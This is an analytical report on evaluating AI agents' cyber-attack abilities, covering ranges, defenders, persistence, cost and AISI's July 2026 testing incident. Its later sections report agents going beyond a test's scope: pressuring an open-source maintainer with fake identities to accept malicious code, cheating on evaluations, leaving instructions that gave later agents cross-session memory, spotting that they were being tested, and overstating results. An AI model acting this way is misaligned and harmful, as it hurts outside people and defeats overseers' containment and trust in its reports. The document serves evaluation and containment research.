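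Which gaps matter depends on the attacker. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), a set of best practices from people who build evaluations, starts with the threat model and derives the test from it. Whether access survives a restart matters to a spy agency that plans to stay for a year, but it may not matter to a ransomware gang that finishes in a day.

### Defenders who respond

When AISI tested GPT-5.5, it noted that its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI later said it was adding active defences. Zero Energy's automated protection only partly meets the need for active defenders, because nobody responds to what it detects. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) describes a similar set-up, a live network of several machines with the same kind of automated protection.

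*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) goes further by adding AI agents that monitor the network, strengthen it and respond while the attacker is at work. It runs the same scenarios with and without these defenders to measure how much difference they make. The paper argued in April that unchanging ranges, however complex, offer less and less resistance to the best agents, because attackers succeeded between 41% and 100% of the time on the ones it tested. GPT-5.6 Sol later failed on Zero Energy, which shows that an unchanging network could still stop a strong model, though it didn't stop the next model.

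In attack-and-defence contests, agents on both sides work on the same target at once. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) compared attack and defence on 23 targets and found that agents patched flaws more often than they broke in. The difference was not statistically significant when patches counted only if the service kept running. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) held 20-minute matches between models across ten machines, and most ended in ties. A tie could mean that the sides were equally good or that 20 minutes was too short for either side to achieve much.

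Adding a defender also makes the score harder to interpret, because it now depends on two systems. Suppose an agent's success rate on a defended network rises from 40% to 60% in a year. The agent may have improved, or the defender may have been weaker the second time. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* points out that both sides benefit from the same progress in AI, so an attacker's score could stay level for years while its ability grew greatly. Keeping the same defender would make scores comparable, but that defender would soon be out of date.

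### Changing targets and long campaigns

Networks also change for reasons unrelated to the attack. *CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) criticises most existing benchmarks for stopping once the agent gets in, even though a service restart or a reboot could easily remove its access. It gives the agent a foothold at the start and tests whether the agent can keep it through a series of disruptions. The benchmark has 203 core tasks, with extensions that add several machines and active defence. The core tasks only partly meet the requirement for a changing target, because their disruptions are planned and don't depend on what the agent does.

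Real campaigns can last much longer than any of these tests. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) describes AI systems that could automate campaigns lasting months, and suggests that models might be capable of this within years. A three-month campaign would last about 50 times as long as GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy. A test that long would also finish too late for its result to be useful. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and AISI had already published results for its successor by 1 December.

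Chen and colleagues' disruptions partly get around this problem, since a few reboots in one test can simulate weeks of ordinary maintenance. They don't reproduce some other processes that take weeks, such as defenders gradually piecing together evidence.

An agent on a long campaign must also carry what it has learned from one session to the next. Evaluators have good reason to prevent this, because separate runs are much easier to analyse if each starts from nothing. In July 2026, however, an agent that AISI was testing left public instructions, which later agents found and used. This gave the agents a form of memory across sessions, which AISI was not trying to test.

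### Several agents at once

Hundreds of agents shared discoveries in the Hugging Face intrusion, so a test of one agent could miss much of what a group can do. OpenAI's expert-led trials partly address this by letting Astra run up to 64 subagents. To measure what the subagents added, OpenAI would need to compare those trials with similar ones that used a single agent.

More agents also give defenders more chances to detect them. *StealthBench* (2026), which covers how easily a defender could notice an agent, leaves groups of agents to future work. It suggests that when agents delegate tasks, one agent's error could cascade through the others.

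### Detection, recovery and budgets

A run on Zero Energy counts as a success whether the agent was careful or conspicuous. *StealthBench* measures the difference between what agents can solve and what they can solve without recklessness, which it calls the "stealth gap". For example, if an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks but only 35 of them carefully, the gap is 25 percentage points. *StealthBench* found a gap across the model families it evaluated.

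AI judges decide what counts as reckless by reading records of the agents' actions. The researchers have not yet checked whether real detection software reacts to the same mistakes, or whether agents could learn to look careful to a judge while still making them. Until someone does, the stealth gap is a plausible estimate of the risk of detection rather than a measurement of it.

The agents in *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of open ranges published in June, altered their attack code to get past defences on individual machines but still left warning signals. They also struggled with long sequences of actions after getting in. GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that the finding about long sequences is already out of date, but they provide little evidence on whether agents still leave warning signals, because nobody was watching for intruders during the tests.

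Evaluators also need to know how an agent handles failure. Irregular's CyScenarioBench tests this, but its published result for each model is an average success rate, which combines recovery with planning and adaptation. Astra could have reached its 59% by rarely failing, or by failing often and usually recovering. The second pattern would give defenders many more chances to notice it.

How many setbacks an agent can recover from depends on its computing budget. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that, on AISI's two earlier ranges, each doubling of computing power improved performance by about the same amount, with no plateau. A score measured at a single budget may therefore understate what an agent could do with a larger one. AISI has also found that raising the budget changes how fast the best models appear to be improving.

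The table compares some public tests with each requirement.

| Requirement | Meets it | Meets it in part | Does not meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fixed route | Zero Energy, FrontierCyber | *AgentCyberRange*, where agents also found flaws outside the benchmark | ExploitGym, which accepts only the intended flaw |
| Defenders who respond | *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* | Zero Energy, with automated protection only | The Last Ones |
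| Targets that change | *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* | The core tasks of Chen and colleagues | Zero Energy |
| Long runs with memory across sessions | None of these tests | Zero Energy, with runs of many hours | *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, with 20-minute matches |
| Several agents working together | None of these tests | OpenAI's expert-led trials | *StealthBench* |
| Measures of detection and recovery | None of these tests covers both | *StealthBench* for detection, CyScenarioBench for recovery | Zero Energy |
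| Results at larger budgets | The Last Ones | AISI's narrow tasks, which normally have a fixed limit | *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026), with a limit of $3 per attempt |

### What open-ended runs cost

Running the model is a small part of the expense. If each of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs on the Zero Energy range had cost the median of $168, the total would have been about $2,000. Each run would have cost 56 times the $3 that *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* allows for an attempt at a puzzle, but even the total is small compared with the expense of the five months people spent building the range. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer". But success rates on it already can't show which Astra model is better.

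Evaluators need many runs to compare models that succeed only some of the time. *AgentCyberRange* reports that results varied a lot between runs. If one model truly succeeds in half of its runs and another in three quarters, evaluators would need about 58 runs of each to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. At $168 a run, that would cost just under $10,000 per model.

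Testing with and without defenders, at three budgets, would multiply the number of runs by six and bring the cost to about $58,000 per model. The real figure would be higher, because larger budgets and AI defenders would add to the cost. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that saves money by ending tests once their estimates are precise and continuing those that are still uncertain. It saves less when results vary a lot, because precise estimates then take more runs.

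Tests on real targets are hard to repeat. FrontierCyber uses current software and hardware, and Irregular is reporting the flaws Astra found to the affected organisations, which will presumably fix them. A later model would then face a harder version of the same challenge. Irregular avoided this by comparing Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same snapshot of the benchmark. But if it keeps an old snapshot for years, new models may learn about the flaws in training, as OpenAI suspected with ExploitBench.

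Different organisations also need common conditions to compare models. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found in a joint evaluation that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed leading US closed models on cyber ability. Such a comparison would be hard to make on networks where defenders responded differently to each model.

A long run also makes it harder to tell which ability determined the outcome. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. Much of that was probably text the model read repeatedly, but even if only 1% was new, the record would be over 500,000 words long. Evaluators therefore use AI to help read the records. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* uses two models as judges to work out how six agents got their answers on 240 challenges. The judges come from different companies to reduce bias, although one of them, Claude Opus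 4.8, was also one of the six agents.

Reading the records matters because agents cheat. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Cheating may be hard to define on an open range, because evaluators have promised to accept any route. They need to distinguish an unexpected attack on the simulated company from an attack on the test itself, but an agent looking for any weakness could attack either.

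### The case for keeping tests of single stages

If an agent gets into a network in only 20 of 100 full operations, evaluators can watch it try to keep its access only 20 times. Chen and colleagues start the agent with a foothold, so every run provides evidence about persistence. Their benchmark therefore needs fewer runs to measure persistence, provided that the foothold resembles one the agent would have gained itself. Single-stage tests can also show when one ability lags behind the others, as evasion did in Irregular's tests of Astra.

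Evaluators can also record stages within a longer operation. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) gives agents partial credit on capture-the-flag tasks, whereas existing evaluations tend to emphasise completion. *The Offensive Frontier*, by the US consulting firm Booz Allen, describes an index with one score for finding flaws and another for how far a model gets through the kill chain on a live network. The firm bases its scores on network traffic and machine logs rather than the model's own reports, which is a sensible precaution because GTG-1002's agent often overstated its results.

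Scoring an agent by the furthest stage it reaches allows it to depart from a fixed order, but gives little credit for going back to find a better route, which is a large part of what continuous operation adds. I would keep single-stage tests for diagnosis and use open-ended runs to judge what an agent can achieve.

### AISI's testing incident

An agent can do more harm when a test gives it more freedom. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. Agents in a routine cyber evaluation had been acting against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

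AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped from their test environment. The access was meant to let them download tools and work under conditions like those of a capable human attacker. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full ability. Both choices made the evaluation more realistic, and AISI says both were common practice.

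The evaluation consisted of 122 runs with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test's scope. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%).

These percentages are poor estimates of how often the models would misbehave elsewhere. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by Mythos 5, and later agents reused accounts and material that an earlier one had left behind, so the runs were not independent. The same problem could distort an ordinary success rate, because an agent that finds another's work may succeed at something it couldn't have done alone.

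AISI thinks the difficulty of the task contributed to this behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope. But this doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had not told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people, because it had been unsure whether models with alignment training needed such instructions.

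The institute stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier, on 25 July. The alert came from general security monitoring rather than anything designed to watch the evaluation. AISI is now introducing finer controls on network access and monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions as they happen. It will also require a specific justification for giving agents internet access.

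AISI is also adding checks that tasks can be solved by the intended route, since near-impossible tasks seem to push models towards breaking rules. Such checks are difficult to combine with open-ended testing. Zero Energy has no intended route, so its designers could not have checked it that way before a model succeeded. They ran it without internet access instead, which limited the harm a stuck agent could do to anyone outside.

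### Realism and containment

Other organisations had this problem too. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations that summer. In August 2025, a year before its own incident, AISI had warned in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* that more capable models are harder to evaluate safely.

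OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion to strengthen isolation and network controls. In November 2026, it reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its frontier training now runs without live internet access. Evaluators face the same trade-off between isolation and realism. A real attacker can look up documentation, download tools and contact people. An agent without internet access can do these things only if the evaluators simulate them, so a low score may partly reflect what they left out.

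An isolated test can still be hard. On Zero Energy, both Astra models built or repaired their own tools, and AISI might have learned less about that ability if the models could have downloaded everything. Isolation probably limits a test most when the attack depends on outside people or services, which a closed network can imitate only roughly.

Realism can also make an agent's behaviour harder to interpret. AISI still doesn't know when its agents understood they were acting in the real world, or how far they believed they were in a fictional scenario. It is also difficult to hide the signs of a test. In an April 2026 experiment, an agent in one of AISI's isolated environments worked out which organisation was running it, despite countermeasures. If models behave differently when they recognise a test, a contained evaluation may not show their full ability or how they would use it.

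Simulations let evaluators study out-of-scope behaviour without putting real systems at risk, but their results can disagree. OpenAI gave models some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placed tempting fake targets in the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. On 28 September 2026, however, AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on software that others rely on) more often than previous OpenAI models did.

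The two tests used different situations, so both results may be right. Together, the results mean that evaluators can't rely on a model's good behaviour in one simulation when deciding how much access to give it in the next. AISI concluded from the July incident that containment should not depend on the model choosing to stay within its boundaries.
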